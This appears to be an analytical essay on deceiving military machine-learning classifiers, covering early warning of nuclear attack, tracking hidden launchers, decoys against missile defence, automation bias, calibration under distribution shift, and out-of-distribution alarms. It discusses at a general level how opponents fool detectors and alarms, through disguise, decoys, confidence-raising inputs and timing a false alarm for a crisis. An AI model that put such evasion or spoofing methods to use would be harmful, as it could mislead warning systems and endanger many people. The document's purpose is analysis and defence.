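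Suppose the paint pattern from the example has a 50% chance of working, and failure in a crisis would do as much harm as success would do good. Using it untested is then worth nothing on average. The army could first try it in a calm period, when little depends on the outcome. But even a successful test leaves only a 20% chance that the pattern will survive, so the option to test is worth only about 4.5, compared with 47 for a pattern that the army knows will work. Testing secretly on captured drones or substitute models would recover some of the lost value. Armies can also send signals at an enemy's systems to see how the systems respond, but this may show the enemy what interests them.

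Knowledge of the target also goes out of date. In the original example, each period brings a 10% chance that an unused pattern expires and a 10% chance that a crisis arrives. The army gets to use the pattern in a crisis only about 53% of the time. Otherwise the pattern expires first, and an army that can't query the enemy's detector may not find out until its trucks are on the road.

Axelrod, crediting William R. Harris, notes that if important events are rare and the risk of losing a secret builds up each year, much of the secret's value may be gone before the next event. The holder then has an incentive to use it in peacetime, for example to influence which weapons the other side buys. An army might display decoy launchers for years so that its rival spends money on the wrong defences.

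Much deception is constant, such as spam and Russia's decoy drones. The model can account for this and still favor waiting in other cases. For an army that loses trucks to drones every week, successful deception in an ordinary period might be worth 10 instead of 1. If a method survives use 80% of the time, constant use is then worth about 79 and waiting about 65. If it survives only 20% of the time, constant use is worth about 23 and waiting 47. The same army could sensibly paint stripes on its trucks every day and still hold back a trick that its first use would give away. The deception seen in Ukraine may therefore be a poor guide to what either side has in reserve.

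Some tricks need constant preparation to work once. Before three German warships escaped through the English Channel in February 1942, the Germans had gradually increased their jamming of British radar, and the operators got used to blaming the interference on the atmosphere. In 1943 the British repeatedly sent fast Mosquito bombers along the same route to Berlin. When eight Mosquitoes flew that way on the night of 17 August, the Germans prepared for another raid on Berlin, while the main British force attacked the rocket research centre at Peenemünde. A classifier that learns from recent data could learn the same kind of false expectation. In these cases the peacetime or everyday record contains signs of the preparation, but they don't look like an attack to the people watching.

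The model also leaves out the possibility that the holder chooses when the crisis happens, since Axelrod assumes that the stakes don't depend on whether anyone uses the secret. A government planning an invasion sets the date itself. If it plans to attack three periods from now, the pattern has a 73% chance (0.9^3) of lasting until then, compared with 53% for an army that waits for a crisis to happen. If it fears that the enemy is about to retrain his detector, it might even attack earlier, so retraining could bring forward the crisis as well as the use of the trick.

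Real crises also build up over days or weeks, so high stakes today are often followed by higher stakes tomorrow. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this dependence, though they say it would be worth considering over very short intervals. Axelrod notes that in a broader class of models, a simple threshold may not be the best rule. An opponent might hold back at a level of tension that would otherwise justify using his trick, because he expects a better opportunity next week.

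### Does evasion increase with political tension?

Official military doctrine calls for withholding signals until war, and Andrle's account is consistent with this. It is reasonable to infer from this practice, and from the incentives in the model, that some army is now saving a trick against a learned classifier. A government that hides its radar settings would probably also hide a weakness it found in enemy software. But no public dataset appears to compare attempts to evade classifiers with a measure of political tension.

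Such a dataset would be hard to build, because a successful evasion often leaves no trace. Defenders also look harder when they are worried. Suppose an opponent makes 100 attempts every month, and analysts find 10% of them in calm months and 30% in tense ones. Reported attempts will triple from 10 a month to 30, although the opponent hasn't changed anything. To correct for this, analysts would have to randomly select and check the same share of inputs in calm and tense months. Few commanders would let them spend time during a crisis on vehicles that nobody had flagged.

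## What could a deceived classifier do in a nuclear crisis?

Nuclear-armed states need to know when missiles are coming towards them. Some also try to track each other's hidden launchers and submarines, or to shoot down warheads in flight. A learned classifier could help with all three tasks, but its mistakes would do different harm in each. A false warning could start a war that nobody intended. A tracking system that seems to find every enemy launcher could tempt a government into an attack it can't win. A missile defence that mistakes a balloon for a warhead wastes an interceptor, and the real warhead may get through.

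### Warning of an attack

Early warning consists of the sensors and procedures used to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars later pick up the missiles in flight. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. Leaders who want to launch their own missiles before the enemy's arrive therefore have only minutes to decide.

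If the system misses an attack, the country may lose its missiles in silos, its bombers on runways and perhaps its leaders. Its submarines at sea would probably survive and could still retaliate. If the system raises a false alarm and the leaders believe it, they may start the nuclear war themselves. Being able to retaliate after an attack lets a country wait when an alarm looks doubtful. Without that ability, it has more to lose from missing an attack, and so more reason to act on an alarm that may be false.

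Little is public about the use of machine learning in nuclear systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, says it is unclear how large a role machine learning already plays in any country's early warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that integration is under way without adequate safeguards. These last two accounts could both be right,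 since a low-priority programme can still go ahead without enough checks.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from government documents and contracts that the United States is adding AI to systems that try to predict missile launches. Predicting a launch is probably harder than detecting one, because a burning rocket engine is distinctive, while preparations for an attack can look like an exercise.

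Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers of a learned warning system would also have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from. Test launches and space rockets can show a classifier what a single launch looks like, but not what a large attack looks like. Examples of large attacks have to come from the simulation, which contains only the kinds of attack that its designers thought of.

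An attacker could look for a kind of attack that the classifier's designers left out. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, imagine an enemy who becomes convinced he has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the system will classify as safe. He might then strike first even if he is wrong. The exhaust of a large rocket would be difficult to hide, but cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat and don't follow a predictable path, so they leave more room for deception.

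An outsider could also try to cause a false alarm. A nuclear-armed enemy would rarely want to, since the victim might retaliate for an attack the enemy hadn't made. But Horowitz notes that third parties might also hack or spoof such systems, and they might not fear retaliation in the same way.

### How context changes an alarm

Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely on a day when an attack is under way as on any other day. This number is the alarm's likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds of an attack. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 100,000 before the alarm, the odds were 1:99,999. The alarm raises them to 1,000:99,999, a chance of about 1%. If political tension had already raised the chance to 1 in 100, the alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a chance of about 91%.

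| Chance of an attack before the alarm | After an alarm with a ratio of 1,000 | After an alarm with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |

The last column shows what happens if false alarms become ten times as common. This could easily happen in a crisis, when armies test missiles, jam radars and attack computer networks. An officer who still used the peacetime ratio of 1,000 would then be 91% sure of an attack when he should be 50% sure. Even if 91% is correct, a leader who launches has a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

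Nobody knows either number in this calculation. The ratio of 1,000 would have to come largely from simulations, and how likely an attack seemed before the alarm is a political judgement. Two advisers could agree on everything about the satellites and still disagree about whether the chance of an attack after the alarm is 1% or 91%.

The timing of a false alarm therefore matters at least as much as the average rate. If the system almost never misses an attack, a ratio of 1,000 means about one false alarm in 1,000 days. The chance of one during a 13-day crisis is then about 1.3%, or about 12% if the crisis makes false alarms ten times as common. Someone who can cause a false alarm on purpose can choose when it happens, and has the same reason to save the trick for a crisis as an army with a secret paint pattern.

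### Five missiles and an airliner

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right that the alarm was false, and its cause was apparently sunlight on high clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket exhaust. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

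The first of these reasons can be added to the alarm calculation. Suppose that only 1 in 50 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few. The small number is then 25 times as likely in a malfunction as in an attack, which reduces the 91% from the tense day to about 29%. These figures are invented, but they show how much an expectation about the enemy's plans can change the meaning of an alarm. An enemy who knows that watch officers dismiss small attacks can exploit this by starting with a small one, aimed at the leaders and their command posts.

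Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the computer. This is hard to know, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But they would have decided at a very tense time, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

On 3 July 1988, expectation had the opposite effect. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress had probably played a part, and that a key crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack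 he expected.

Neither case involved a learned classifier, since Oko and the Vincennes's combat system both used conventional programming. A person corrected Oko's faulty alarm in 1983. The Vincennes's crew misread correct data in 1988, so a more accurate sensor would not necessarily have saved the airliner.

A crew under fire has good reason to think an air attack is more likely than usual. The crew of the Vincennes mistakenly let this expectation also change what they thought the altitude readings showed, so they counted it twice. An officer using a learned classifier could make the same mistake by adjusting for political tension when the classifier's score already takes it into account.

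### Finding hidden launchers

Many nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on vehicles or submarines, which are harder to find than silos, so that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. This ability is called a secure second strike. An enemy's tracking system can miss a launcher, which can then fire back, or it can mistake a decoy or a civilian lorry for a launcher, leading the enemy to fire a weapon at it.

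Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and the enemy's system has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and it misses 2.5 launchers on average. Even with a 99% chance of finding each launcher, the chance of finding them all is only about 60%. A single missed launcher can destroy a city, so accuracy that would be excellent in the road example is poor here.

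The attacker also has to hit the launchers he finds. Geist and Lohn report a calculation by their research institute, the RAND Corporation, of how far a launcher could drive while a missile was on its way. With a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. In the example, attacking the 47 or 48 launchers that the system finds takes about 140 of the larger warheads. If the country adds 150 decoys that the system flags just as readily, the attacker needs about 570.

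Researchers have long tried to automate the search. According to Geist and Lohn, an American project in the late 1980s tried to use rules written by experts to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans against Soviet mobile missiles. More recently, Horowitz writes, the US Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to collect data about the oceans and use reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, to track objects better than people can. These research efforts don't show that any state relies on a learned classifier to follow another's nuclear forces.

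In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy, and that hiding them is therefore becoming an unreliable way to protect them.

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 study, argued the opposite in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains his reasons. One is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. An analyst needs some theory of which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't supply one. Another comes from the theory of computation. Each new sensor helps rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but the computation needed to fit all the data together can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

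Lin also stresses that the hunted country will respond. It knows its own launchers better than the hunter does and can test decoys and jammers on them in advance. The hunter must plan an attack without knowing which of these it will face. When radar made bombers visible, air forces responded with jamming, clouds of reflecting strips and low flying.

The argument from computation seems weaker. Lin concedes that it applies to the worst possible battlefield, and that an approximate answer may be good enough for an ordinary one. The argument from deception is stronger, because an attacker has to find nearly all of a country's launchers, so the country needs to hide only a few. Horowitz adds that the attacker must track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to his weapons and strike before they move. He is also sceptical about tracking submarines, because watching the sea well enough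 would take a huge number of sensors, with better batteries and communications than are now available.

These arguments are about whether a disarming strike would work, but governments act on what they believe. Geist and Lohn say that a tracking system can be destabilising if others merely think it works. A country that fears for its launchers may build more of them, put them on higher alert or fire them early in a crisis. A system that almost works might even be more dangerous than one that does.

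Successful deception can also be dangerous if the enemy doesn't know about it. Suppose a country hides its 50 launchers in forests and parks 50 decoys in the open, and the enemy's classifier identifies the decoys as the real launchers with high confidence. The real launchers are safe, but they no longer deter the enemy, who thinks it can destroy them. If the enemy attacks, it will face full retaliation. The country can reduce this risk by revealing that it uses decoys, but not which ones they are.

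### Warheads among balloons

Interceptors that defend a country against long-range missiles usually try to hit the warheads in space. Since space has no air to slow down light objects, a balloon travels along with a heavy warhead. An attacker can make balloons look like warheads, or put each warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

Official and independent assessments of the American missile defence system differ. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), says the system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* says the system has not been reliable even in carefully scripted tests, and the problem of telling warheads from decoys "remains unsolved". The group has long criticised missile defence.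 But the official claim covers only simple countermeasures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that American rivals have developed missiles with decoys, jammers, multiple warheads and manoeuvring warheads.

The American system has 44 interceptors. Suppose an enemy fires five missiles, each with one warhead and ten decoys. That makes 55 objects, so the defender can't fire at all of them. If he uses a classifier that flags 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys, it will flag 4.5 warheads and 10 decoys on average. That leaves about three interceptors for each flagged object, up from less than one per object without the classifier. But the chance that it flags all five warheads is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the classifier misses at least one warhead, so the defender doesn't fire at it.

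Now suppose the enemy puts its warheads in balloons, and the sensors can't tell them from decoys. The classifier flags both at the same 20% rate, so on average it finds one of the five warheads. It still flags 11 objects, close to the usual number, so the operators might not notice anything wrong until four warheads had got through. As with the foam drones that look armed on radar, the defender would need to measure something else, such as a small difference in temperature or in how the objects move.

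The defender has only a few minutes to act. A false alarm wastes an interceptor, while a missed warhead may destroy a city. Lowering the threshold would flag more objects, but the defender would run out of interceptors sooner. A government that trusts its missile defence too much may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. The other side may respond to the defence by building more missiles, and Geist and Lohn note that missile defence can drive an arms race even when it doesn't work.

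Chinese researchers have published work on using machine learning for this task. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes papers from 2017 and 2018, by researchers connected to the Chinese military, that use AI to recognise missiles from several sensors' measurements. Published research doesn't show what any army has deployed. Developers would also have to guess what the enemy's best decoys look like, as they do with the radar modes that armies reserve for war.

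### Would machine learning make nuclear war more likely?

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops at which specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks were too hard for AI to change much. "Alarmists" feared that AI would work well enough to frighten a rival, or fail when someone relied on it. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could trick AI.

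Tricking a classifier can make war less likely or more likely, depending on what the classifier does. A country that can fool its enemy's tracking system has less reason to fear a disarming strike, and so less reason to fire early, but an attacker who thinks he can fool a warning system has more reason to strike first. One workshop group argued that nearly all learning methods are vulnerable to manipulation and that states could use this to keep their launchers hidden. If so, the warning systems those states want to build would presumably have the same weakness.

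Geist and Lohn also see benefits. A more reliable warning system would produce fewer alarms like the one in 1983, and better intelligence about a rival's preparations could show that the rival isn't planning an attack. Horowitz adds that software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. The extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the alarm rather than to launch earlier.

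Horowitz argues that militaries have strong reasons to be careful, because they want their systems to work and don't want to give up control over nuclear weapons. This is plausible for the systems that directly warn of attacks or send launch orders. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) think the danger lies more in the systems around them. These include satellites that relay messages and images, the simulators planners use to test strategies, and even the news officials read. Such systems get less protection, and engineers are more willing to put machine learning into them.

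Some of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) gives the example of American satellites that warn of both nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks. An enemy in a conventional war might interfere with such a satellite to protect its short-range missiles, and the United States could take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Avin and Amadae point out that the attacker may not know the system has a nuclear role.

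They admit that it is hard to describe a full path from a compromised outer system to an unauthorised launch. Their argument shows where to look for weaknesses, but not how likely a disaster is. It also fits better with Horowitz's view than it first seems, because if armies are cautious about machine learning in the core systems, they will probably try it first in the outer ones.

Horowitz thinks a country's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on its confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. A confident country has little to gain from automating its response, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. He suggests that this could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and that North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted for the same reason.

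The disputes about tracking and warning are connected. If Lieber and Press are right, better tracking will make some countries less confident in their second strike, and so give them more reason to automate their warning systems. If Geist is right that deception keeps launchers hidden, these countries can be patient, provided they believe him. A public claim that AI can find every launcher could therefore do harm even if false. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to test such arguments, because the use of AI in nuclear systems is at too early a stage.

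### Can a person catch the error?

Petrov's case is the usual argument for keeping a person between the warning system and the decision, but a person is a useful check only if they are willing to disagree with the computer. Researchers call the tendency to trust a machine too much automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a display, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

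Suppose a watch officer can recognise nine out of ten false alarms when he judges the data himself. If he does so only a third of the time and otherwise accepts the computer's answer, he catches three out of ten. He would still look like an adequate check in peacetime, because the computer is nearly always right when it reports that nothing is happening.

How much people know about AI seems to affect this bias. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from people or AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer overconfident in AI. But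 the participants were members of the general public, and none of them had to decide whether a missile attack was under way.

Wehsener and colleagues asked officials and AI researchers to play national security advisers in a crisis between four fictional countries. The scenarios gave AI a growing role, first collecting data, then giving advice and choosing targets. The players trusted human sources more than machine ones. Some said that leaders have learned how much to doubt a report from a person, but not one from an algorithm. Others replied that people overrate intelligence from human sources. The players were often willing to leave the systems on during the crisis to see how well they performed, though some didn't want to rely on them.

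The two results are compatible. The players knew a lot about AI or sat beside people who did, and the AI researchers kept asking about test results and tampered data. A tired officer on a night shift would have no AI experts nearby to ask those questions. The exercise also didn't measure the size of the gap in trust, so it is weak evidence about how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

Horowitz expects trust to change over time, from too much while a technology is new, to too little after some failures, and finally to about the right amount. He suggests that a little too much doubt may be useful in missile warning. This makes sense for a country with a secure second strike, which can survive doubting a real alarm, but a country without one may find such doubt too dangerous.

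### One verdict or two

People can question an alarm more easily if they can see where it came from. The American rule, which experts call dual phenomenology, requires two systems to indicate independently that a missile is on its way. If a satellite indicates launches and the radar shows nothing, the officers can see the conflict.

Richter and Tom report that Chinese experts favour a different approach, in which software fuses the data from several sensors into a single assessment. Fusion makes an error in one sensor matter less, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and can detect a missile sooner. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones. But fusion can hide disagreement between sensors. In the case of the satellite and the silent radar, an officer might see only "attack, 80%", and he couldn't tell whether both sensors had indicated an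 attack with fair confidence or one had indicated it with certainty and the other had detected nothing.

An opponent who can fool only one of the sensors can't cause a full alarm under the American rule. In a fused system, one strong false signal might be enough, depending on how the software weighs the sensors. The American rule also has a drawback, since an attacker who wants to delay a real warning has to blind only one sensor.

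Richter and Tom think that China probably doesn't require dual phenomenology, although it has built the satellites and radars it would need. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the main worry in them was missing an attack. They also mention an official in China's missile force who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

Richter and Tom accept that this evidence is indirect. Engineers write about sensor fusion because it is an interesting technical problem, and their papers don't cover what China's leaders would need to see before a launch. The fused result might only support separate assessments by satellite and radar crews. Chinese writers also know about the danger of false alarms. In 2021 an expert writing in the official military newspaper used the 1983 case to warn against automated retaliation.

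### What promises of human control cover

According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022, and China agreed on the principle with the United States in November 2024. These promises are meant to rule out a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union reportedly considered such a machine near the end of the Cold War. According to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have chosen a version called Perimeter, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field but always needed a person to act.

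Such promises generally leave states free to use AI in the systems that inform the decision to launch. Horowitz describes a possible agreement under which a country could use AI to recognise launches or watch other states' nuclear forces, as long as a person controlled the launch of its own nuclear weapons. The agreement also wouldn't cover conventional systems, including those whose failure might look like a nuclear attack.

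The United States made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers early warning, but it doesn't specify what the person must be able to see or how much time he must have. An officer would count as in the loop whether he had two minutes to approve a single fused verdict or could compare the satellite with the radar and telephone both crews.

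## How much should a classifier's answer count when an opponent chooses the input?

An officer or analyst who checks a classifier's answer usually sees a score beside it, such as "military, 99%". The score is calculated from the input and the classifier's weights, and it isn't necessarily the chance that the answer is right, though most people would read it that way. Developers have to measure how often answers with that score are right, and they normally do this on inputs that no opponent has chosen.

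### When a score of 99% means 50%

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 99%, 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and so on. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe a common measure of how far a classifier falls short of this, the expected calibration error. Developers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

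error = sum over groups of (the group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 99%, and 95% of them are right. It gives another 400 with an average confidence of 80%, and 70% of those are right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 percentage points.

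A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a program can be perfectly calibrated while giving every input the same probability. On the illustrative road, where 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, a program that gave each vehicle a 1% chance of being military would have no calibration error, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which vehicles were military.

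Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose developers calibrate the road detector on a test set in which half the vehicles are military. A score of 99% is then 99 times as common among military vehicles as among civilian ones. On the road, only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, so the odds before seeing the score are 1:99. Multiplying them by 99 gives 1:1, so a vehicle that scores 99% has only a 50% chance of being military, even though no vehicle has changed its appearance.

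Many networks are also too confident on the inputs they were built for. Developers can often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the score by a constant before converting it into a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the confidence falls from 99% to 91%. The label stays the same, because dividing a positive score by 2 leaves it positive. Developers choose the constant that works best on held-out data, so it is right only for inputs similar to that data.

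### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well classifiers stay calibrated when their inputs change. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures, then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points for three of the methods they compared. The ensemble averages the answers of ten separately trained networks. A quarter of the distorted test sets had errors above the upper quartile.

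| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, unadjusted | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted pictures, but its error rose sharply under strong distortion. The ensemble did best here, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. On data about clicks on online ads, the ensemble's median error of 10.0 points was no better than the single network's 9.7, and temperature scaling raised the error to 11.3.

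In another test, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included DNA from 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Unlike older image networks, three recent designs tested by Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) in *Beyond Overconfidence* were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, got 86.2% of ImageNet pictures right but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. When the researchers distorted the pictures, the unadjusted networks' calibration error fell, because distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset their underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence beforehand, and under the two strongest levels of distortion it increased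 the calibration error of another recent network, EVA, by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

This is an improvement over older networks, but it comes from two errors that partly cancel. An opponent who pushes confidence up far enough will eliminate the margin. Hekler and colleagues also found that their results for web photographs did not carry over well to medical images, so they may not apply to a drone's camera either.

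Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied more realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Using ensembles improved calibration, and so did starting from a large model already trained on broad data. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few pictures unrelated to the task when adjusting its confidence. Several methods designed for changed inputs were not reliably better than simple ones, and improving calibration on changed inputs often made it worse on familiar ones.

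These results are useful to a hospital that buys a new scanner. They are weaker evidence about how a classifier will perform against an opponent, who chooses inputs specifically to make it confidently wrong.

### Certain about noise

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get less like its training data. These networks are built from components that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If someone multiplies all the values of an input by ever larger numbers, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest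 class score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%.

The linear truck classifier from earlier gave one picture a score of 1.5, or 82% confidence. Tripling every brightness value would raise the score to 4.5 and the confidence to 99%. Multiplying the values by ten would raise the confidence above 99.9999%. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because if it divides the score by 2, the brightness values only have to be twice as large to produce the same confidence.

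The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel can't be brighter than white, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real and artificial images. They trained their network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so if it can't distinguish between them for a given image, it should report about 10% confidence. The last column shows results for a network they also trained to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence.

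| Pictures | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, with noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, which has other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures altered to cause errors | 100% | 63.3% |

The ordinary network gave higher confidence scores to pictures altered to fool it than to genuine ones, so a high score was no protection. The extra training worked very well on noise and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look like the training data but show other things. An army's disguised trucks are probably closer to the CIFAR-100 pictures than to noise, since they still look like vehicles on a road.

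### The value of a flag and of silence

An analyst who can't take the classifier's score at face value can use the likelihood ratio of its answer, but the ratio has to allow for what the opponent may have done.

The road detector normally misses 5% of military vehicles and leaves 98% of civilian ones unflagged. The absence of a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that the vehicle is civilian. If disguise raises the miss rate to 80%, the ratio rises to 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way, so the absence of a flag now provides very little evidence that the vehicle is civilian.

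Usually the analyst doesn't know whether the army is using the disguise. Suppose an intercepted message has led her to think a vehicle has a 50% chance of being military, and the detector doesn't flag it. The table shows what she should then think the chance is, depending on how likely she thinks it is that a military vehicle there would be disguised.

| Chance of disguise | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that the unflagged vehicle is military |
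|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 30% |
| 100% | 0.82 | 45% |

Even a 10% chance of disguise more than doubles the ratio. A more accurate detector would help only a little. Even if it found every undisguised truck, the ratio in the second row would still be 0.08, because most of the remaining doubt comes from the chance of disguise. Many quiet days before a crisis may do little to reduce that doubt, for the reasons given earlier.

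Decoys instead make a flag less likely to be right. Suppose the trucks are undisguised but the army parks 400 decoys along the road, and the detector flags 90% of them. It flags 95 military vehicles, 198 civilian ones and 360 decoys. The share of flags that are right falls from 32% to about 15%.

The analyst may see nothing unusual in the scores, because a well-disguised truck scores as low as a civilian lorry and a good decoy scores as high as a real military truck. She might notice a change in the number of flags, which falls from 293 to 218 with the disguise and rises to 653 with the decoys. But an army that uses both can hide that change too. If it disguises its trucks and adds about 83 decoys, the detector flags 293 vehicles as usual, but only 20 of them, or 7%, are military. The army would need luck or inside knowledge to match the number that closely, but traffic varies from day to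 day, so a rough match would probably be enough.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Some developers add a second program that scores how familiar each input seems compared with the training data and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. A person can look at the rejected inputs. The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence, which fails for the reasons Hein and colleagues found. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers, 72% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and all of the noise altered to raise confidence.

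More elaborate alarms use signals from inside the network, but attackers can raise or lower those signals too. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that the best current alarms are still highly vulnerable. An opponent can make a strange input seem familiar, so that it gets through, or make ordinary inputs seem strange, so that the people who check rejected inputs are overwhelmed. Some earlier alarms resisted one of these attacks but were vulnerable to the other.

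Stoica and colleagues propose making many noisy copies of each input and scoring each copy for familiarity. Their method uses the median of these scores and how much they vary. The scores of familiar inputs tend to stay close together, while those of unfamiliar inputs vary more. A few very strange inputs get scores that are steady but low, so the method counts steadiness as a sign of familiarity only if the median is above a threshold. Under attack, it beat earlier methods by up to 40 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

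That is a large gain, though the noise trades performance on ordinary inputs against resistance to attack. The paper also attributes the method's resistance partly to the fact that it doesn't use gradients. This reason is weak by itself, as earlier defences that only hid their gradients showed.

Training a classifier to resist attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting unfamiliar inputs under attack. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a small artificial problem that has two known classes and two regions of unfamiliar inputs. A program could in principle classify every input correctly and detect every unfamiliar one, even under attack. The example suggests that developers also need to attack unfamiliar examples during training. It is only a toy example, but the conclusion is plausible because ordinary adversarial training never shows the network an unfamiliar input.

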